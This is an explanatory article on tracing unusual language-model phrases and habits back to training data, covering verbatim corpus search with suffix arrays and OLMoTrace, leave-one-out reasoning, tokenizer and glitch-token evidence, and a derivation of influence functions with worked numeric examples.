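# Tracing unusual language model outputs and punctuation habits to their training data

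## How training text becomes model behaviour, and why the source of an odd output gets lost

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its phrases and punctuation habits form during training rather than being written by hand. In training, software fits the program to an enormous body of text called the training corpus. Some of these habits are odd enough that people ask which text they came from. The field of training data attribution tries to answer this by estimating which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour.

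"Vegetative electron microscopy" is one such oddity, a phrase that sounds technical but means nothing. A Russian chemist who looks for misconduct in scientific publishing noticed it in a since-retracted journal article, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Investigators treat such wording as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated articles. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two articles from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

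Snoswell and colleagues gave several language models snippets of the original papers to see whether they would continue with the nonsense phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently did. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. Based on public information about the models' training datasets, the team named Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages, as the "most likely vector". The evidence does not support a firmer claim, because GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size as well as in data, OpenAI has not released the corpus, and the team did not test a second GPT-3 trained without the suspect pages.

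### From text to weights

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released in June 2026, has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, according to its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, and software uses those probabilities to pick the next one. The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, of which MAI-Thinking-1 has roughly a trillion.

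Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software runs the model over passages from the corpus and compares its predictions with the token that actually came next. The error, or loss, is small when the model gave that token a high probability. After each comparison, the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Microsoft AI did this over 30 trillion tokens, then over another 3.55 trillion in "mid-training", a shorter phase with more science, mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus but is not yet an assistant.

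Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example prompts with answers that the model should imitate. Models can write these answers too, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that models generated all of the ones used for MAI-Thinking-1. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

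All these stages change the same weights, and ordinary training leaves no record in them of which text caused which change. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes teaching models to carry source tags, notes that the explicit link to the source is lost once training has compressed the data into weights.

### Four meanings of "origin"

The question "where did this phrase come from?" has at least four meanings, and they can have different answers.

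One way to trace an output is to look for a document that contains the same words, a verbatim match. Anyone with the corpus and a good index can check such a match, but it alone does not show that the document caused the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) warn users of their search tool about this in *OLMoTrace*. The same caution applies to tools that retrieve text the model represents in a similar way to its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers such a tool under the label "Similarity not causation".

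Tracing an output to its source can mean looking for a document whose removal would change the output. The leave-one-out effect measures that change. It is the value of some measurable behaviour, such as the probability of a phrase, in a model trained on the whole corpus, minus the value in a model trained on the corpus without that document. Knowing for certain that a document was in the corpus does not supply this figure. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, makes the point that even a complete record of a corpus's history does not reveal how the model would have behaved without a particular example.

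*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy. The team trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were so regular that a model could continue them without having seen them. A much stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

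A habit can also come from a pattern spread over many documents, none of which matters much alone. Grammar is a likely example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still accepted the construction, having learned it from related ones. However, Oba and colleagues planted invented words in training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect hints. It is therefore unsettled how much a model can learn from scattered evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues concede that when a model does learn a behaviour this way, no subset of documents fully isolates it.

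Finally, an odd output can come from a reward given in post-training. There may then be no source document, since the reward is a score on an answer that the model wrote. Talkie, a model built on English text from before 1931, may be an example. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog in April 2026, its developers report that one version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles", the list-shaped articles of the modern web. They blame feedback from a present-day AI model, which is plausible but not proven. Willison notes that the project had two known hazards, later text slipping into the corpus and the use of modern models in fine-tuning.

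### A worked example

Suppose a toy language model only counts adjacent pairs of words, and its whole corpus is two sentences, "check the ledger twice" and "the ledger clerk laughed". It starts a sentence with "check" half the time, because one of the two sentences starts that way. "Check" is always followed by "the", and "the" by "ledger". In the corpus, "ledger" is followed once by "twice" and once by "clerk", so the model picks "clerk" half the time, and "laughed" always comes next. The model produces "check the ledger clerk laughed", which isn't in the corpus, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

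Neither sentence contains that output. A search for matching words would correctly find "check the ledger" in one and "the ledger clerk laughed" in the other, but it wouldn't show how much each sentence contributed.

Removing a sentence and recounting gives its leave-one-out effect. Without "check the ledger twice", no sentence can begin with "check", and without "the ledger clerk laughed", "clerk" cannot follow "ledger". The probability drops to 0 either way, so each sentence has an effect of 1/4. The two effects add up to 1/2, twice the output's original probability. Because the output needs both sentences, it makes no sense to say that each is responsible for half of it, or to add their effects as if each were separately responsible for all of it.

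Copies distort the measure in the opposite direction. Including each sentence in the corpus twice leaves every proportion, and the model, unchanged.

| Training sentences | Chance of starting with "check" | Chance of "clerk" after "ledger" | Probability of the odd sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Without "check the ledger twice" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Without "the ledger clerk laughed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
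| Each sentence twice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each sentence twice, minus any one copy | 1/3 or 2/3 | 2/3 or 1/3 | 2/9 |

Removing one copy now lowers the probability only from 1/4 to 2/9, an effect of 1/36. The four effects add up to 1/9, less than half of the 1/4 to be explained. Each sentence looks one-ninth as important as before, even though the model has not changed.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark of fine-tuned models for which the correct sources are known. Existing attribution methods consistently did worse when a fact appeared in more documents or when the data contained decoys worded like the query. An odd phrase that circulates on the web usually has both copies and similarly worded variants.

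### Practical obstacles

The first difficulty is the size of the training data. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI crawled and parsed about 1.2 trillion web pages. According to Willison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Nobody reads through a corpus that large, and even searching one requires an index and a lot of storage. Snoswell and colleagues point out that Common Crawl alone is millions of gigabytes, too much for most researchers outside the large technology companies.

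Most outsiders can't search a model's training data because developers don't release it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The index had changed its indicators and added companies since the previous year, so the two averages are not directly comparable, and the low score is a more solid finding than the drop.

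The existing disclosures are of little use for tracing a phrase to its source. Microsoft's data summary of August 2026 gives the size of the training data as "more than 10 trillion" tokens and names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. It describes the most important web domains only by type, such as news outlets, blogging platforms and study sites, and Microsoft keeps its deals with data suppliers confidential. The technical report gives far more detail about methods, but Microsoft AI withholds the full list of datasets there too, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the documentation for Inkling.

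Even if an investigator finds the right web page, the model did not train on the page as it stands, because developers clean their data heavily. At Microsoft AI, filters for policy violations, adult content and the like cut the 1.2 trillion pages to 794 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 423 billion, and removing near-duplicates left about 190 billion. Quality filters then reduced the English general web pages from this crawl to roughly 4.6 billion. Any of these steps may have removed a page that is easy to find online today.

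The pipeline also changes the text it keeps. For PDF files, it extracts the words with optical character recognition, strips headers, footers and reference lists, and rejoins words hyphenated across lines. For scientific web pages, it rewrites equations in a uniform notation and converts the document to markdown, a plain-text way of marking headings and emphasis. Most of these changes are repairs, but conversion can also create text that no author wrote. In the earlier case, scanning software produced "vegetative electron" by joining words from two columns.

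Deduplication also obscures where a text came from. When the same passage appears in several datasets, Microsoft AI keeps it only in the dataset that ranks highest on a fixed list. A sentence that appears in a book and on a thousand websites may therefore count as book text or web text, depending on the order of that list. The developers warn that changing one dataset can shift data from one source to another even when no new content has been added. Attributing a habit to books therefore partly reflects how the datasets were ranked.

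Suppose now that the investigator works at the laboratory and has everything, the final text included. The arithmetic of training still mixes the examples together. In its basic form, one training step is

new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ᴮ) / *B*

where *B* is the number of examples in the batch, *g* is the gradient of one example (the direction in weight space in which its loss rises fastest) and *η* is a small step size. Only the sum enters the weights. Two examples that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel, and a thousand that pull the same way leave one combined shift. The next step starts from the new weights, so the contribution of an example also depends on what the model trained on before it. Post-training then moves the weights again, under different data and different objectives, and *DebugLM* calls the attribution signals "fundamentally unstable"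 under these conditions. A laboratory could log which examples entered which step. The log would not contain the missing quantity, which is what the model would have been like without one of them.

Retraining does provide that quantity, but it takes a lot of computation. Microsoft AI pretrained its base model on about 8,000 high-end processors. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of a single document would require a second such run, and ranking every document would require one run per document. Sindlinger and colleagues call this infeasible for large models, which is why the field relies on influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect without retraining. They add that the leave-one-out effect is itself unreliable, because randomness in training can make a second run differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the missing document, and because the effect tends to miss documents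 that matter only as a group.

In practice, developers can retrain small models and vary whole sources instead of single documents. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models to choose its mixture of data. Those trained on a mixture heavy in science and mathematics predicted scientific text better than those trained on a mixture heavy in code. But among models with 23 billion active weights, trained on about 20 trillion tokens, the one trained on the code-heavy mixture overtook the other midway through training and stayed ahead. The developers suspect the cause was two sources with good scientific content but many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. The result of a retraining test on a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

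## Searching the training text for the same words

An investigator who cannot afford to retrain a model can still check whether the odd phrase occurs in the training corpus, and in which documents. The search needs an index built in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works at the scale of a training corpus and for phrases of any length.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

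Infini-gram relies on a suffix array, a sorted list of the positions in a text. A suffix is the stretch from a given word to the end of the text. The corpus "the cat saw the dog" has five suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 2 | 5 | dog |
| 3 | 3 | saw the dog |
| 4 | 1 | the cat saw the dog |
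| 5 | 4 | the dog |

The array holds only the numbers in the middle column (2, 5, 3, 1, 4). The program looks up the words in the corpus when required.

A binary search for "the dog" starts in the middle of the list, at "saw the dog". Since "the" comes after "saw" in the alphabet, the program can discard the first three entries. It then checks "the cat saw the dog". The first word matches, but "dog" comes after "cat", so the program discards this entry too. The last entry begins with "the dog", and the number beside it shows that the phrase starts at the fourth word of the corpus. The search took three comparisons. Each comparison halves the number of entries left, so doubling the corpus adds only one more, and about 40 are enough for a trillion tokens.

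Sorting also puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. For example, only the entries in places 4 and 5 begin with "the". To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates the count from their places, without going through the entries in between. Counting a phrase that occurs a million times therefore takes about as long as counting one that occurs twice.

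Infini-gram does the same with tokens, which it stores as numbers and sorts by number instead of by letter. A token takes two bytes and a position in the array takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu, Min and colleagues built the index in about two days on one machine, using 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever its length. The older method, a table of counts for every sequence of five tokens, would have filled 28 terabytes and could not have counted longer sequences.

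### OLMoTrace step by step

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, which allowed it to build OLMoTrace, a tool that shows which parts of a model's response occur word for word in that model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. Only 1.6 billion of those tokens, or about 0.03%, come from post-training.

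The tool first looks for maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the response that occur in the corpus and are not part of a longer matching stretch. Suppose the corpus is again "the cat saw the dog" and a model writes "the dog saw the cat". The longest match starting from the first word is "the dog", because "the dog saw" is not in the corpus. The longest match from the second word is "dog", which the tool drops because it is part of "the dog". The next two words give "saw the" and "the cat", and the tool drops the final "cat" because it is part of "the cat".

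Each starting point needs only one search to find its longest match. The tool searches for the rest of the response from that point, in this case "the dog saw the cat". The corpus does not contain this text, but the search still finds where it would fall in the sorted list, just after "the dog". The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be next to that position, so the tool compares the text with the entries on either side to find the length of the match. It runs the searches for all starting points in parallel. A span may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or a line break.

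A long response contains far more matches than anyone would want to see, so the tool has to choose. It gives each span the score

score = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2) × … × *p*(token *n*)

where *p* is the share of the whole corpus that a token makes up. Long spans and spans with rare words score low, and the tool keeps the lowest scores. Ten tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus score 10⁻²⁰, while four tokens that each make up a millionth score 10⁻²⁴, so the tool prefers the shorter span. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, which comes to 23 for a response of 458 tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, and the documents they retrieved were less relevant.

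This selection works better for odd phrases than for punctuation habits. Punctuation marks are common tokens, so they do little to lower a score, and the rule about line breaks excludes most layout habits. An exact search for a dash would also return an enormous number of documents, with no reason to choose one over another.

For each span that remains, the tool retrieves up to 10 documents, picking them at random if more than 10 contain the span. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full in any single document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula, using the prompt and response together as the query. Stronger colours mark the spans and documents with higher scores.

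Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the search and retrieval on 98 conversations from inside Ai2. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and processing each one took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk and no graphics processors. A human expert also rated the top documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same results slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and mostly agreed with the expert about which documents were better. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the tool, which raised those averages to 1.82 and 1.50. Because the same model guided the adjustments and rated the results, the final figures may be somewhat too high. The ratings also measure only whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it affected the response.

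When it launched in April 2025, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 added a newer family with its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*. Willison quotes Ai2's suggestion to ask Olmo 3-Think (32B) a general-knowledge question and then inspect the matches. The core code is open, and any provider with a model's full training data could run it.

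### A false date traced to post-training data

Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes how OLMoTrace helped explain a factual error. The 13B model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it should know nothing, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace highlighted the words "of my last update in August 2023, I cannot provide real-time updates or" in the model's response and found them in post-training examples. Ai2 concluded that the model "may have learned" the date from these examples, and removed text containing knowledge cutoff dates from the 32B model's post-training data.

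It is very plausible that the examples caused the false date, because the wording is long and specific and the model was trained to imitate the examples that contain it. Pretraining text that ends in 2022 is also unlikely to contain an assistant describing its last update in August 2023. But the claim is still untested. Ai2 does not report what the 32B model said about its cutoff afterwards, and comparing the two models would not have been a clean retraining test because they differ in size.

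The case also shows that a model's statement about its training can come from a different source than the contents of that training. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes work by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, who found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match the information it learned in training.

### Why a match is not a cause

In the toy example, every word of "the dog saw the cat" is part of a match, but in the corpus the cat saw the dog. Matches in real responses can be just as uninformative. In the newsletter article *Meet OLMoTrace*, one highlighted span in a response about Microsoft's 50th anniversary led to a document about the Soviet Union. Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead developer, told the newsletter that the results are "associations", some of which may deserve a closer look.

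Many matches arise because people reuse the same wording. Liu, Min and colleagues measured this with human writing that was not in their corpus, after removing corpus documents that overlapped with it too heavily. For each token in the writing, they found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also appeared in the corpus. The median run was six tokens long, so a match of that length is normal even when the writer never read the corpus. Using only the longest run to predict the next token, they were right 47% of the time.

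A longer match can also be uninformative when there is only one right answer and a standard way to set it out. In one example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues, OLMo was solving a competition problem and correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The whole calculation, including the answer, appears in the post-training data. Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorised it, but a model that had learned to do the arithmetic would have written the same line.

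The matching text may also fall outside the part of a response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements that OLMo-2-32B gave in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so its share would be small anyway. Even so, a user who wanted to know why the model reached its decision would have found almost all the matches outside the decision itself.

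A comparison can give some idea of how much overlap comes from training and how much from ordinary language. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts for things like tutorials, essays and stories. None was designed to extract training text. These companies do not disclose their training corpora, so the team searched 10 terabytes of public web text collected up to March 2022. They counted only matches of at least 50 characters, about eight English words, and excluded text the model had copied from the prompt.

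Between 7% and 15% of the models' text fell within such stretches, depending on the model. Explanatory writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style answers reached 27%. Only about 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with somewhat older models.

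Human writers overlapped less with the web on most of the same tasks, and the median human text contained no qualifying stretch. The exception was film reviews, where the human average exceeded 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. So language models repeat existing text more than people do, but this comparison alone cannot show why. They might have memorised more, or they might write in a more conventional style.

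Aerni and colleagues therefore asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models could not have memorised reports of the later events, so the difference suggests memorisation. It also suggests that about half of the overlap for the earlier events would have occurred without memorisation. This estimate is rough because the two sets of events differ in more than their dates. Still, even a match of 50 characters or more leaves considerable doubt about whether a particular source influenced the output.

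### Why a missing match proves little

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether text that a model writes with great confidence appears in its training corpus. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its training corpus, the Pile. They took passages from 160 Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics, and had the model continue each passage five times.

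The team measured confidence by perplexity, which for a single token is

perplexity = 1 / *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote. A perplexity near 1 means near certainty. They selected runs of text in which every token had a probability of about 0.9 or more, cut them into overlapping windows of six tokens, and looked up each window with infini-gram.

Only 1,909 of the 4,701 windows, or 41%, occurred in the corpus. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, where long names recur and the Pile contains a lot of biomedical literature. In further runs on the genetics passages, the share stayed close to a third across models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and across different randomness settings. Some of the matching windows were of little use for tracing because they were stock phrases, such as legal disclaimers, that occur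 in huge numbers of documents. About 20% of all windows matched between 1 and 49 times, few enough for a person to check by hand.

These figures probably overstate how much of the text was new. Pythia and the index used different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A window that starts in the middle of a word under one tokenizer may have no exact match under the other, even when the corpus contains the passage. Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend building the index with the model's own tokenizer. On the other hand, the prompts came from Wikipedia pages in the Pile, and the model sometimes repeated parts of them, which would have increased the number of matches. The 59% of windows without a match suggests that the problem is common, but the exact figure is not reliable.

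The experiment also doesn't show whether the training text contained altered versions of the unmatched windows. The deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues comes closer to answering that. The team worked with 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, and their largest model could complete 175,813 passages before the deletion. A retrained model still completed many of the deleted passages. For a random selection of these, the team searched the original corpus for text that differed by fewer than 20 edits. They found near-copies in every case, all of which an exact search would have missed.

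The passages that models memorise often circulate in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B and found many software licences and other boilerplate among the memorised passages.

In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately constructed training data that an exact search would miss. They picked recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a newspaper excerpt and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced every second token with a random one. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the original texts word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally led models to reproduce the text, but cutting it into chunks of 25 tokens surrounded by random ones mostly did not.

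Ordinary documents are rarely damaged this thoroughly, but milder changes are common. Transcripts drop punctuation, scanned pages contain misread letters, and programmers copy code and rename the variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with another search method in preliminary experiments on code with renamed variables, using snippets whose true source was known. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. Every renamed variable breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other documents.

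A longer quotation is normally easier to trace, because fewer documents contain it. But a longer altered copy can be harder to trace, because it has more places where it may differ from its source. An investigator who finds nothing should therefore search for shorter pieces and variant spellings before concluding that a phrase was not in the corpus. Even if the whole phrase was not there, the model may have assembled it from several texts, as in the ledger example.

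### What a tokenizer reveals about a closed model

Outsiders cannot run any of these searches on a corpus a company has not released. They can search public web text instead, as Aerni and colleagues did, but this misses private sources and newer pages. For the rest, they have to rely on what the company releases, which may include the tokenizer's vocabulary, the full list of tokens.

Developers usually build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, which roughly correspond to characters, and finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary is large enough. In "the cat saw the dog", "t" and "h" occur together twice, so the program might first create "th" and then "the". A long token in a finished vocabulary is therefore evidence that its text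 was frequent in the sample. The order of the merges is also evidence of frequency, since the most common pairs are merged first. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* mentions data mixture inference, a technique that estimates the mixture of a training dataset from the tokenizer. The post adds that the estimate may describe only the text used to build the tokenizer.

The difference between those two bodies of text explains why some tokens can make a model behave bizarrely. In 2023, researchers including Jessica Rumbelow found that the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that tokens like it could have this effect. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these glitch tokens and define them as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. A model represents each token as a list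 of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random and becomes useful as the token appears in training. If a token almost never appears, its embedding stays close to random, and the model doesn't learn a sensible response to it.

In this case the odd output came from a near absence of training text. Searching the corpus for the words the model produced would have been pointless, because the model hadn't learned to produce them from any document. Glitch tokens can also come from common text. *A new class of glitch tokens* gives the example of "ortunately", a fragment that behaved like a glitch token. Byte-pair encoding creates such fragments while building longer tokens. Once the longer token exists, the fragment rarely appears on its own, however often people write "unfortunately".

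The problem persisted in 2025. That September, an author writing as fi-le published *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis of gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI had released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes their training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Their tokenizer is public, however. It has 201,088 tokens and extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o. According to the analysis, GPT-5 also uses the GPT-4o vocabulary, so researchers can use what they learn about individual tokens in the open models to choose prompts for the closed one. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people".

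*What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* began by measuring the length of each token's embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens had embeddings with a length near 2, while the longest exceeded 240. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so tokens that never occur should end up with very short embeddings. The longest embeddings included those of everyday English words and of Chinese phrases advertising gambling and pornography. A commenter on the article objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, and that the reasoning about weight decay assumes details of the training set-up that OpenAI may not have disclosed.

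In the second test, fi-le asked several OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name the language of each, four times per token. This test does not depend on embedding length in the same way as the first. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published list, and wrong all four times for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, asked the same questions as a check, was always right, so the phrases could be translated. A model can hardly translate a token whose embedding is still noise, so consistently right answers are good evidence that the token occurred in its training data. Wrong answers are weaker evidence of absence, because a model may have seen a token a few times and learned little from it.

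The analysis concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites, which is a narrower claim than saying it trained on the websites themselves. The phrases also appear on GitHub, the code-sharing site, both in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block, so a model could have learned them from a block list instead. Tokens with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 is perfect agreement). The author points out that this does not make GitHub the source, since a phrase that is common there may be common everywhere.

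## Estimating a document's effect with influence functions

An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how its output would change if it were retrained without a given document. A word search cannot show whether the document affected the output, and actually retraining a large model is too expensive. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects a fitted model, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

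### Deriving the formula

The derivation changes a document's weight in training by a tiny amount, calculates how the model would respond, and scales the response up to full removal. Sindlinger and colleagues set it out in full. Training on *n* examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Suppose one example counts for slightly more or less than the others, so that training minimises

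average loss + *ε* × (loss on that example)

Setting *ε* to 0 gives ordinary training, while setting it to −1/*n* makes the extra term cancel the example's share of the average, as if the example were not in the data.

At the lowest point of the average loss, the slope is zero in every direction. The extra term adds a slope of *ε* × *g*, where *g* is the example's gradient, so the weights have to move until the slope of the average loss cancels it. How far they move depends on the Hessian, *H*, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a small move, the slopes cancel when

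*H* × (change in weights) + *ε* × *g* = 0

Solving this for the change in weights and setting *ε* to −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹*g*

The investigator wants to know about an output, though, and not about the weights. The output under investigation is the query, and its gradient, *q*, describes how the loss on it changes as the weights change. Multiplying *q* and the change in weights entry by entry and adding up the results gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it, which leaves

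influence = *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

The gradient *g* is the direction in which the weights would move if training no longer kept the loss on this example low. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the average loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The query's gradient *q* then shows whether that change makes the output more or less likely.

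A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the output, so the example made the output more likely, and a negative score means the opposite. Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign in front because they measured the effect of giving an example more weight. Some papers still use that form, so readers of a ranked list of influential documents need to check which convention it follows.

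### An example with four numbers

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, *θ*, and always predicts *θ*. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number *x* is (*θ* − *x*)²/2. The average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 4. The gradient for each number is then 4 − *x* and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing *x* will change the mean by (4 − *x*)/4.

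Let the query be the number 5. The model's loss on it is (4 − 5)²/2 = 0.5, and the query's gradient is 4 − 5 = −1.

| Number removed | Its gradient | Predicted mean | True mean | Predicted change in loss on 5 | True change in loss on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 5.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

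The number 10 has a positive influence because the model's prediction would not be near 5 without it. The other three numbers have a negative influence because they pull the prediction away from 5.

The true change in the mean is (4 − *x*)/3, so the prediction is always three-quarters of the true change. It falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with the example still included. The error is 0.08 for the number 3 and 0.5 for 10, the unusual point. With *n* numbers, the prediction would be (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so this particular error almost disappears in a large dataset.

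The errors in the query's loss are larger because the formula also approximates that loss with a straight line. It predicts that removing 1 would reduce the loss by 0.75, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.5. But the formula still ranks the four numbers in the right order, and an investigator looking for the source of a phrase mostly needs the order.

### Making the Hessian manageable

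A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 100 million weights, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. The Hessian may also have no usable inverse, because the loss of a neural network can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard fixes. One replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. The other, called damping, adds a small positive number *λ* to the curvature in every direction.

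The gradients are a problem too, because each one has an entry for every weight in the model. Sindlinger and colleagues compress them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s to produce a much shorter list. The product of two compressed gradients is, on average, close to the product of the originals, so a program can compress each training example's gradient once and reuse it for any query. They also scale all gradients to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the rankings.

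Leaving out the Hessian takes the least computation. Gradient similarity, or GradSim, does this by comparing *q* and *g* directly, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. It needs only one compressed gradient per example.

GradSim can misrank training examples because it ignores curvature. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is (2, 1). One training example has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their GradSim scores are 2 and 1. With the Hessian, the scores are 2/100 = 0.02 and 1/1 = 1, so the second example is 50 times as influential as the first. Loss on the rest of the data rises steeply when the first weight changes, so removing one example would hardly move that weight.

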